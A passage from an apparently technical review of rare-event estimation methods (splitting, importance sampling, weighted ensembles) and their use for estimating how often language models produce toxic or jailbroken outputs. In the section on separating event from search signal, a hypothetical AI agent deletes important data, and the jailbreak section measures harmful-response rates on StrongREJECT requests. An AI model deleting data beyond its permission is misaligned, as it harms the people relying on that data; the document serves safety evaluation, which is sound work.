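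q(end) − q(start) = √(2/β) ∫ ∇q · dW

where dW is the random push at each moment. The committor changes only through the pushes, by an amount that depends on its slope in their direction. The loss squares the difference between the two sides, with f in place of q, and averages it over many short paths.

This equation holds for every path, whereas the one-step equation holds only on average. One path per starting point is therefore enough, and every state along it contributes. A version for log q adds a second integral. The user fits this version to both q and 1 − q so that states near A and B receive enough weight.

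They tested the loss on the Müller–Brown potential, a standard two-dimensional landscape from chemistry, and compared the results with a reference committor computed on a fine grid. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units. With 16,000 recorded states, the new loss was slightly more accurate than three established losses that need equilibrium data. With paths from uniformly random starting points and the same amount of simulation, it was clearly more accurate than the two-path version of the one-step loss. The logarithmic version had the smallest errors.

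Because Pigeon and colleagues didn't fully tune the established methods, they conclude only that the quality is similar. They trained 100 networks for each setting and reported the one with the lowest held-out loss, so the results show the best each loss can achieve.

They then ran the full cycle on a different landscape, where a Z-shaped route connects two valleys. The user supplies only two small discs, one in each valley. They fitted the first score to 20 short paths from around the discs and used it for splitting runs in both directions. They cut all the trajectories into 400-step pieces, added the pieces to the training data with their weights, and refitted the score. They stopped after four iterations, when the fitted values on a fixed set of states from successful crossings hardly changed. By then, the training data held 60,000 pieces.

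For the final comparison, they ran splitting ten times in each direction with 100 trajectories. The landscape is symmetric, so both directions have the same crossing probability. The estimates, in units of 10⁻⁷ with 95% intervals, were:

| Score | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the straight line between the valleys | 0.34 ± 0.66 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Learned committor | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
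| Reference committor | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 |

The straight-line score gave estimates about 16 and 57 times too low, and its intervals exclude the correct value. The forward interval for the learned score implies a relative standard error of about 39% per run, compared with an ideal of 38% for 100 trajectories. Ten runs are too few to measure the error precisely, but the learned score was close to the best possible for an event that ordinary simulation would rarely produce.

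The training data include up to 24 million time steps. Simulating that many takes little compute for a particle in a plane but may not for a driving simulator. Runs that start from the failure side are also harder to arrange for a car, because a car that has crashed doesn't return to normal traffic. The nearest substitute is to start from scenes just before a collision.

### Learning from weaker agents

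Failures can also come from a system that fails more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, applies this idea to reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. They note that direct Monte Carlo can miss an agent's failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computation as training took. But the agent failed more often earlier in training, and those failures are already recorded.

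They train a network to predict, from the starting conditions, the probability f that the agent will fail, which is the committor at the start of the run. They use f for importance sampling instead of splitting. They draw starting conditions x in proportion to p(x)f(x)^α, where p is the usual distribution of x and α is an adjustable exponent, run the final agent from each one, and weight the failures to correct for the altered distribution. If f is accurate, α = 1/2 gives the smallest variance. A poor predictor makes the method less efficient, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as f stays above some positive floor.

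The search found a failure with 198 times fewer runs than direct Monte Carlo in one test setting and 3,100 times fewer in another. These reductions apply to finding a failure, not to estimating its probability.

The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. Suppose the predictor gives a failure probability of 0.5 to one unusual kind of start, which makes up 1% of all starts, and a floor value of 10⁻⁴ to the rest. If the strong agent's failures all come from the unusual kind, an exponent of 1/2 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of about 42 compared with direct Monte Carlo. If they all come from other starts, it increases the number by a factor of about 1.7. An exponent of 1 would cut the number by a factor of 98 in the first case and increase it by a factor of 51 in the second.

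*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) uses the same predictor but trains it only on data from the last phase of the agent's training. Agents from that phase are more like the final agent but fail less often, so the predictor has fewer failures to learn from.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) lets the altered distribution of disturbances depend on the current state, so the method can account for what happens during a run, unlike a predictor that uses only the starting conditions. The paper compares this method with direct Monte Carlo and two other importance-sampling methods on four test problems, with 50,000 samples per trial. The reference values come from 10⁷ direct samples, which is enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10%. At 10⁻⁶,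 the same number of samples would contain only about ten failures, so the comparison provides little evidence about much rarer events.

### Freezing the score

The theorem that splitting estimates are right on average holds for any score, as Lucente and colleagues emphasise, provided the score does not depend on the random numbers of the run that uses it. Suppose 1,000 drives start out equally dangerous, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a collision, and one collides by chance. If the user refits the score to these drives, it may mark the early states of the drive that collided as dangerous. Rescoring the same drives then discards the other 999, replaces them with copies restarted from those early states, and multiplies the estimate by 1/1,000. About one of the copies collides, so two of the 1,000 drives in the new population have failed, and the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³.

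The safe procedure is to stop training, fix the score and the number of trajectories, and make the final estimate from new runs with new random numbers. Runs made during the training cycle can also be used in the estimate, because the score in each round depends only on earlier rounds, but the user must decide in advance how to combine them. Picking the learned score whose estimate looks most plausible would bring the bias back. For a single-input problem, the score must also be fixed, but the kernel can still cause bias.

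Some methods use the learned function directly in the estimate. Hartmann and colleagues use importance sampling that steers the simulated process, and calculate the probability from the solution of the steering problem instead of reweighting the trajectories. This avoids unstable weights on very long trajectories, but the estimate is generally biased when the solution is approximate.

### Checking a learned score

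Lucente and colleagues suggest the Brier score, which is the outcome loss computed on data the fit hasn't seen. It doesn't require knowing the true committor, but it distinguishes poorly between good and bad score functions when failures are rare. In the driving example, one in 10,000 of the drives that reach the five-metre mark has the pedestrian in the road. Over all drives that reach the mark, the exact committor has an expected Brier score of 9 × 10⁻⁶, and a function that is zero everywhere has 10⁻⁵. A test set of 10,000 such drives would usually contain no collision, and the zero function would then get the better score.

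Comparing the spread between runs with the ideal value, as in the tables above, tests the score where splitting uses it, but runs that all miss the same route to failure would also pass this test. Direct simulation is the most reliable check, and Lucente and colleagues could use it because their events were common enough. For rarer events, a user can also check other quantities, such as how long failures take to develop. This check revealed a problem with the linear score in the Charney–DeVore test.

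Another check follows from the rule of Garvels and colleagues that all states on a level should have the same chance of success. The user starts 100 new simulations from each state where a trajectory first reached some level, and counts how many reach a higher level. Large differences between states mean that the score leaves out something important, and the states with the most successes often show what it is.

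Pigeon and colleagues' stopping rule is a weaker check because it compares each fit with the previous one on states from trajectories the cycle has already found. Two successive fits can agree almost perfectly while both miss a second route to failure. Training several scores from different starting data and comparing their estimates, as with hand-made scores, gives more protection against this.

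### From physical models to neural networks

These physics experiments had two or six variables, similar to a simple driving test, where the positions and speeds of two cars on a straight road take four numbers. A scene with ten road users takes at least 40, and a controller with memory adds its internal state. Lucente and colleagues found that about five transitions were enough for a good fit in both of their models. They hope that this holds in higher dimensions, because the useful data lie near the transition paths, but they warn that the choice of distance measure between states may become critical.

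The one-step equation and the outcome loss apply to any simulator whose state includes everything that affects the future. The Itô loss needs a process driven by many small random pushes whose values the simulator records, and a controller that switches abruptly between actions fits that description poorly. The Itô loss doesn't apply to language models, because their randomness is a choice among discrete tokens.

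For a perturbed image, the committor is the failure indicator, which is either 0 or 1. A network trained on the outcomes will still produce values between 0 and 1, and these may rank the inputs usefully. But the values reflect how well the training examples separate failures from non-failures, not the chance that an input will fail. Their quality also depends on how many failures the training set contains, whereas the logit margin can rank inputs without any failures.

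In text generation, the state of the trajectory is the prefix, which is unusually large. Each new token lengthens the prefix, so a prefix never recurs within a response, and there is no obvious distance measure for finding its analogues. Any learned guide for text therefore has to generalise from its training prefixes to ones that no simulation has produced.

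## Classifier scores for harmful text

Harm classifiers are one kind of learned score for text, and developers have already trained many of them to moderate chats and grade safety tests. Each gives a text a number that rises with how harmful the text appears. Liu and colleagues evaluate stories with a toxicity classifier called ToxiGuardrail. It can also score an unfinished story, so it can guide the sampling without extra design work. How well it guides the sampling depends on what its score measures in an unfinished text.

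### From a text to a number

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a profanity classifier with one learned weight for each token in the vocabulary. The classifier adds the weights of all the tokens in a text, plus a constant, to get a total t, which it converts to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A text counts as profane if the probability exceeds a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.999 corresponds to t = log 999, or about 6.9.

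Most harm classifiers replace the sum with a neural network that takes word order and context into account, but many still end with a total, which they may convert to a probability. The total and the probability rank texts identically until rounding merges the highest probabilities, as it does with softmax scores. Very negative totals stay distinct as tiny probabilities, unless the software computes them as one minus the probability that the text is harmless. In that case, totals of −20 and −30 both become exactly 0, and the texts tie. Graders that answer only yes or no, or give a mark from 1 to 5, produce plateaus in any number format.

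### Scores on unfinished text

The profanity classifier scores an unfinished text by summing the weights of the tokens written so far, so the score doesn't reflect which tokens are likely to follow. Suppose two stories have reached 20 tokens without a swear word and both score −4, but one describes a picnic and the other a drunken quarrel. The quarrel may be a thousand times as likely to contain profanity by token 50, yet the scores are equal. A single swear word with a weight of 12 would take either story past the cutoff. The score therefore gives the algorithm little basis for selecting between texts until a swear word appears, at which point the event has already happened.

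Liu and colleagues describe the same weakness in learned classifiers. The start of a response contains little evidence of harm, so prefixes with very different continuations get similar scores. As more of the response appears, the score better predicts whether the full response will be harmful.

A classifier may also score part of a response higher than the whole, for example when a model begins to answer a dangerous request and then declines. If the score of a trajectory is the highest value it reaches, this response can pass the threshold even though the finished text is harmless. Bréhier and Lelièvre correct for paths that cross the threshold and fall back by multiplying the estimate by the share of final samples that are real failures, and the same correction applies here.

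The model's own next-token probabilities can indicate danger slightly earlier. Yang and colleagues smooth the profanity score by replacing each token's weight with the average weight under the model's distribution over possible next tokens. In the quarrel, this average rises as soon as a swear word becomes likely, even if the model then picks another word. They use the average to train a sampler, but it could also rank prefixes in a splitting run, although it covers only one token ahead.

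### Groups instead of ranks

Liu and colleagues' method, the weighted ensemble, only has to group prefixes with similar futures, not rank them. At each checkpoint, it assigns about the same number of prefixes to every occupied group, however probable the group is. Suppose 1,000 prefixes, each with weight 0.001, fall into ten groups. A group of 10 prefixes, with a total weight of 0.01, receives 100 copies, each with weight 0.0001. A group of 700 prefixes shrinks to 100, each with weight 0.007. The method draws the copies at random in proportion to the parents' weights.

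Liu and colleagues prove that with N prefixes the variance of the estimate approaches σ²/N as N grows. Write q_k for the committor of a prefix at checkpoint k, which is the probability that the finished text will be harmful, and let K be the last checkpoint. Their two sums then combine into

σ² = Var(q₁) + Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} Σ_b (π_{k,b}² / α_{k,b}) H_{k,b}

Here π_{k,b} is the probability that the model's text is in group b at checkpoint k, and α_{k,b} is the share of the N prefixes that the method assigns to this group. H_{k,b} is the variance of q_{k+1} among texts in group b at checkpoint k. The gain over direct Monte Carlo is p(1 − p)/σ², and a gain of 2 means the method needs half as many samples for the same accuracy.

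The factor π²/α shows how the grouping affects the variance. In the example, the group with probability 0.01 gets a tenth of the prefixes, so its factor is 0.001, compared with 0.01 if prefixes were allocated in proportion to probability. The group with probability 0.7 also gets a tenth, so its factor is 4.9 instead of 0.7. The contribution of the harmful futures to the variance therefore falls tenfold if they lie mostly in the small group and rises sevenfold if they lie mostly in the large one.

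Random groups of equal probability always give a higher variance than direct Monte Carlo. Each checkpoint's term is then the full variance of q_{k+1}, so σ² = Var(q₁) + … + Var(q_K). The last term is p(1 − p), the variance of direct Monte Carlo, and the others come from copying and dropping prefixes at random.

More groups don't necessarily help either. If the user divides a group into parts with 99% and 1% of its probability, and the parts have equally variable futures, the group's contribution nearly doubles because the method puts half of the prefixes in the 1% part. The best shares of prefixes are proportional to π√H, but H depends on the unknown committor.

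### Toxic stories

The main test uses TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt describes a girl who tries to open an old cabinet "when suddenly", and the event is a toxic continuation. Liu and colleagues generated 1,048,576 stories directly and estimated a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 13 toxic stories. This reference estimate therefore has a relative standard error of about 28%.

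Each weighted-ensemble run used 14,336 stories, and the results cover 40 random seeds. Some runs grouped the prefixes by classifier score throughout. Others first used k-means clustering to group prefixes with similar internal activations in the language model, then switched to the classifier score at the eighth checkpoint. The table's direct Monte Carlo row follows from the formulas for 14,336 independent stories.

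| Grouping | Mean estimate (10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Classifier score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then classifier | 1.19 | 2.9 | 9% | 1.01 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then classifier | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.16 |

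The classifier alone was worse than direct Monte Carlo, although it returned zero far less often. The best combination was about twice as efficient. Liu and colleagues also estimated each checkpoint's contribution to the variance, and most were much smaller with activations than with the classifier alone. This supports their explanation that the classifier is of little use early in a story.

The evidence for the size of the gain is weaker. Even the best grouping had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability, so reducing the error to 10% would take about 260 runs, or 3.7 million stories, compared with 8.1 million for direct Monte Carlo. If the estimates were normally distributed, 40 runs would place the gain of 2.16 between about 1.3 and 3.2, and skewed estimates make the range wider. The reported share of zeros matches 34 runs better than 40. Two adjacent layers gave gains of 1.01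 and 2.16, and the figures were selected from results for different layers and switching points, which tends to favour lucky results.

The mean estimates don't show which method is more accurate. Liu and colleagues report that the classifier's mean was 50% off and the best grouping's was 4% off, but with 40 runs the standard errors of these means are about 61% and 25% of the reference, which is itself uncertain by 28%.

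Two other common measures did not show the difference. With the classifier alone, 97% of the final stories were toxic, compared with 77% for the best grouping. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted toxic stories would carry the same information, was 751 for the classifier alone and 752 for the best grouping. It doesn't account for many of the stories sharing a parent.

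The 97% also suggests a risk that the runs may not have shown. Nearly all the probability weight is then on the remaining 390 or so harmless stories, which have an average weight of 0.0026. If one of them turned toxic in its last few words, it would add about 200 times the true probability to the estimate. If this happened in one run out of 3,000, it would double the variance, and it would probably not show up in 40 runs.

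The classifier alone clearly did well enough on another prompt, "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". The reference probability was 4.39 × 10⁻⁵. The mean estimate was 4.41 × 10⁻⁵ with the classifier alone, and between 3.76 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.30 × 10⁻⁵ with three combinations that started from activations. The reference is based on 46 toxic stories, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

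### Jailbreaks on larger models

The second test used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with the benchmark's official evaluator as the classifier. Liu and colleagues tested two instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,024 responses per run. The Llama results below come from five runs, and the reference values come from 10,000 direct samples. The last column gives the standard deviation that direct Monte Carlo would have with 1,024 responses.

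| Category | Reference | Classifier alone | Activations, then classifier | Direct Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0177 ± 0.0041 | 0.0223 ± 0.0052 | ± 0.0050 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0206 ± 0.0118 | 0.0319 ± 0.0076 | ± 0.0060 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0040 ± 0.0015 | 0.0031 ± 0.0007 | ± 0.0016 |

Starting with activations gave a mean closer to the reference in all three categories. But for the two more common events, direct Monte Carlo with the same number of responses would have been about as precise or better. The weighted ensemble appears to have an advantage only for illegal goods, where its variance is about five times lower, and that estimate is very rough because it comes from five runs. The events are also too common to test a method for rare events, since 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 cases of disinformation.

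The classifier's mean estimate for disinformation is more than three standard errors below the reference, even though the estimator is unbiased. The most likely reason is that the estimates are skewed and the five runs included none of the rare high ones.

The method also needs the model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through an interface. For that case, Liu and colleagues suggest grouping prefixes with a separate text-embedding model, but they leave this to future work.

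### Separating the event from the search signal

Yang and colleagues object to the more basic assumption that the score used to define a failure should also guide the search for it. Their first reason is that many failures are yes-or-no events, such as an AI agent deleting important data, with no natural scale for how close the agent came. A score of 0 or 1 for such an event would just be the failure indicator.

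Computing the committor for a prefix requires summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens. The committor's value before the first token is also the probability that the user wants to estimate.

The remaining option is to learn a score from samples, but that takes examples of failure, which ordinary samples rarely contain.

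They therefore define the event with a yes-or-no rule and search for it with a separate quantity, the search signal. A good signal varies among texts that don't fail and is high throughout the failure set, and failure tends to be more likely when the signal is higher. The signal may also be high for harmless texts. In the data-deletion example, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. It would also be high for agents that lack permission to delete anything, which would waste samples. A signal that missed one way of deleting data would be worse, because the search would undersample that way and the estimate would usually be too low.

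Their own method, importance sampling, trains an altered copy of the language model to raise the search signal, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's next-token probabilities. It then samples texts from the altered model and weights them to correct the estimate. Training uses 38,400 texts for most events.

Yang and colleagues test 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. In most of these events, a chosen token appears somewhere in the text. They chose such events because the next-token probabilities recorded along ordinary samples give precise reference values, even for probabilities of 10⁻⁹. They measure success by the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth.

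For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples after training, while direct Monte Carlo needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used roughly 950 times less compute. Training made the method a poor choice for common events. For example, direct Monte Carlo used about 60 times less compute to estimate the probability that "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order in ten tokens, which is 0.0026.

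With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 15 for the rarest GPT-2 events. If the altered model produced the event in half of its samples and covered all the ways of producing it evenly, 128 samples would give a standard error of only 9%. Most of the error therefore probably comes from uneven coverage of the event.

These results show that a very good separate signal can be used to find extremely rare events. For a token event, the signal is the average log-probability of the target token, which tracks the event almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues chose informative signals to isolate the difficulty of training the sampler. In preliminary tests with signals that covered more than the event, the method still worked, but the error grew with the mismatch between signal and event.

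The profanity test is closer to harmful text. On ten-token texts with a cutoff of 0.999, the method needed 64 samples on GPT-2 and 384 on Gemma-2, compared with about 35,000 and 47,000 for direct Monte Carlo. The Monte Carlo counts correspond to probabilities of roughly 9 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁵, so this classifier event was far less rare than the rarest token events.

Liu and colleagues agree that the committor is too hard to estimate, but conclude that a guide only has to separate prefixes with different chances of harm. The language model already computes activations, and using them requires no positive examples, which avoids the difficulty of learning a score. They still need a numerical classifier for finished texts, but only because the later checkpoints group prefixes by its score. For a yes-or-no event, activations alone would work.

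The method may still find clusters of activations that reflect topic or style instead of danger, and it uses as many prefixes on a rare harmless cluster as on a rare dangerous one. Telling the two apart requires estimating the committor, which requires examples of harm. A gain of 2.16 at a probability of 10⁻⁵ is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work at 10⁻⁸.

### Scores on finished text and learned guides

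A method can avoid scoring partial texts by changing finished ones. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* with TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories. They study how often the model writes a story that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula called the automated readability index. They also study how often it writes a story to which it assigns a very high or very low log-probability.

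Their sampler cuts a finished story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The rule for accepting makes the stories follow a tilted distribution

p_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)

where p(x) is the model's probability of the story x, φ(x) is its score, and λ sets how strongly the sampler favours low scores (or high ones, if λ is negative). They run the sampler at several values of λ and combine the samples to estimate probabilities under the original model. Unlike adaptive splitting, this method depends on the scale of the score.

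Dorman and colleagues distinguish the score that defines the event from the score that biases the sampling. The second may be an approximation of the first that takes less compute, though they use the same score for both in their experiments. Yang and colleagues propose a similar separation.

Yang and colleagues ran this sampler on their token events, using about 1.4 times as much compute as their own method. It estimated moderately common events accurately but found no instance of events with probability below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this failure to the sampler's local changes, which make isolated groups of texts hard to reach. Methods that repeatedly select high-scoring texts and shift the model towards them also failed on the 50-token events, so a sampler can fail even with a good signal if it uses that signal badly.

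Two other approaches learn to steer the model's sampling. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains twist functions that assign a value to each prefix and change the next-token probabilities accordingly. For a yes-or-no event, the ideal twist function is proportional to the committor. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors to the model's activations to make harmful outputs more frequent, then weights the samples to correct for the change. The paper reports that this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct Monte Carlo for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

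Both approaches need examples of the event when the user supplies only a yes-or-no rule, which is why Yang and colleagues left them out of their comparison. Liu and colleagues included them, using 10,240 texts for training and 4,096 for the estimate in the toxic-story test. At a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the training texts would contain 0.13 toxic stories on average before any steering. The standard deviation between runs was 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ for twist functions and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for activation vectors, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for direct Monte Carlo with the same total number of texts. In the jailbreak test, twist functions estimated a probability of zero for illegal goods in all five runs, after training on 768 responses that would naturally include about two harmful ones. Larger training budgets might change the result, since a user trains only once and can then draw as many samples as needed.

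### False alarms

All these methods estimate how often a classifier flags a text. The user wants to know how often the text is harmful, and for rare harm the two can differ enormously. Suppose a model writes something truly harmful once in a million responses, and the classifier catches 90% of these cases. Suppose it also flags one harmless response in 10,000. The probability of a flag is

10⁻⁶ × 0.9 + 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

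and only 0.9% of the flagged responses are harmful. A perfect splitting run would return 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the probability of harm, with a small standard error.

The algorithm also concentrates on false positives. It copies the prefixes that lead to flags, and 99% of those lead to harmless text, such as a news report about a poisoning or a story in which a character threatens a dragon. A guide trained on the flagged texts would learn to find more false positives.

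A classifier's confidence doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how common harm is in the data used to calibrate the classifier. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Suppose a developer calibrates one on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. A harmful text is then 999 times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.999. If one response in a million is harmful, the chance that a response with this score is harmful is about 999 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in a thousand.

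A text would need a score of about 0.999999, or a logit of 13.8, to have an even chance of being harmful. Single precision rounds all scores with logits above about 17 to 1, so scores begin to tie just above the range that matters for rare harm. Using the logit as the score avoids these ties. It doesn't make the classifier accurate in that range, and a test set of 10,000 harmless texts is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

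Raising the classifier's cutoff increases the share of flagged texts that are harmful only if harmful texts score higher than the harmless texts it flags by mistake. Some harmless texts can get very high scores, and these can make up most of the flagged texts at any cutoff.

### Relabelling the final texts

The obvious remedy is to have people or a more careful grader read the final texts of a run, then multiply the estimate by the share that is truly harmful. The classifier then only guides the search, and the reader defines the event, in line with Yang and colleagues' separation of the two roles. In the example, this gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.9%, or 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the final texts have different weights, as in the weighted ensemble, the share must be weighted too.

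Estimating the harmful share of final texts by reading them takes a lot of work when nearly all are false alarms. About nine of 1,000 would be harmful, which gives a relative standard error of 33%, and reducing this to 10% takes about 11,000 independent texts. Copies of the same prefix are not independent, so 1,000 final texts from 20 openings may contain hardly more information about the share than 20 texts.

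The reader also makes mistakes, and on flagged texts these can affect the estimate more than the classifier's mistakes do. If the reader wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, the estimate becomes 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the true probability. A reader that reacts to the same alarming words as the classifier would wrongly confirm far more false alarms than one whose errors are independent of the classifier's.

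Relabelling cannot recover harmful texts that the classifier failed to flag. In the example, these texts account for the missing 10⁻⁷, which is a small error. But if the classifier was trained on English insults and the model's rare harm is dangerous medical advice in polite language, the run may never produce a text for the reader to correct. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, a reader would have to check about ten million unflagged responses to find one case.

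A lower cutoff catches some of these cases. On the "rhinoc" prompt, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 raised the probability of a flag from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. A reader would have to check 6.6 times as many texts to cover the same fraction of those flagged, but would then see any harmful stories that scored between 3 and 5. The user can widen the search further by adding a second classifier trained on different data and counting a text as flagged if either classifier flags it, though this still misses harmful texts that both overlook.

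### When the definition of harm changes

The same threshold test shows how much the result depends on the chosen threshold. Definitions of harm also change as developers revise their policies, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found large differences in how safety benchmarks define and categorise harmful behaviour.

A finished weighted ensemble run can be reused when the definition of harmful text changes. The method draws every token from the original model, so the weighted final texts represent the original distribution. The total weight of the texts that meet a new definition is therefore an unbiased estimate of the probability of generating such text. The same holds for splitting runs that keep the weights of all their trajectories, including discarded ones.

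Importance sampling can lose this ability. An ideal altered model for the old definition writes only texts that meet it, so it never produces the newly included ones. If it produces them with probability η, and they make up a share ρ of the new event, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the reused estimate divided by the square of the true probability is at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N

They tested this on the "rhinoc" prompt. Each method prepared for a threshold of 5 and then reused its samples for lower thresholds. The mean estimates, in units of 10⁻⁵, were:

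| Threshold | Direct reference | Classifier groups | Layer 4, then classifier | Twist functions | Activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 | 4.41 | 4.23 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| 4.5 | 6.58 | 6.95 | 6.77 | 5.53 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 7.65 | 7.79 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 |

At a threshold of 3, the newly included stories make up about 85% of the event. Both importance-sampling methods found too few of them and gave estimates about 60% too low. With 4,096 samples and η at 0.01%, the bound gives a relative standard error of at least 132%, and most runs would contain no newly included story.

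This change favoured the weighted ensemble because the same classifier already scored the stories in the new event fairly high, so the copying had multiplied them too. A policy that added a different kind of harm would be harder to handle. If a run guided by a toxicity classifier were reused to estimate the rate of dangerous medical advice, most of that advice would probably be among the many polite responses, where the method keeps few prefixes and gives each a large weight. The estimate would still be right on average, but it could easily be noisier than one from direct Monte Carlo.
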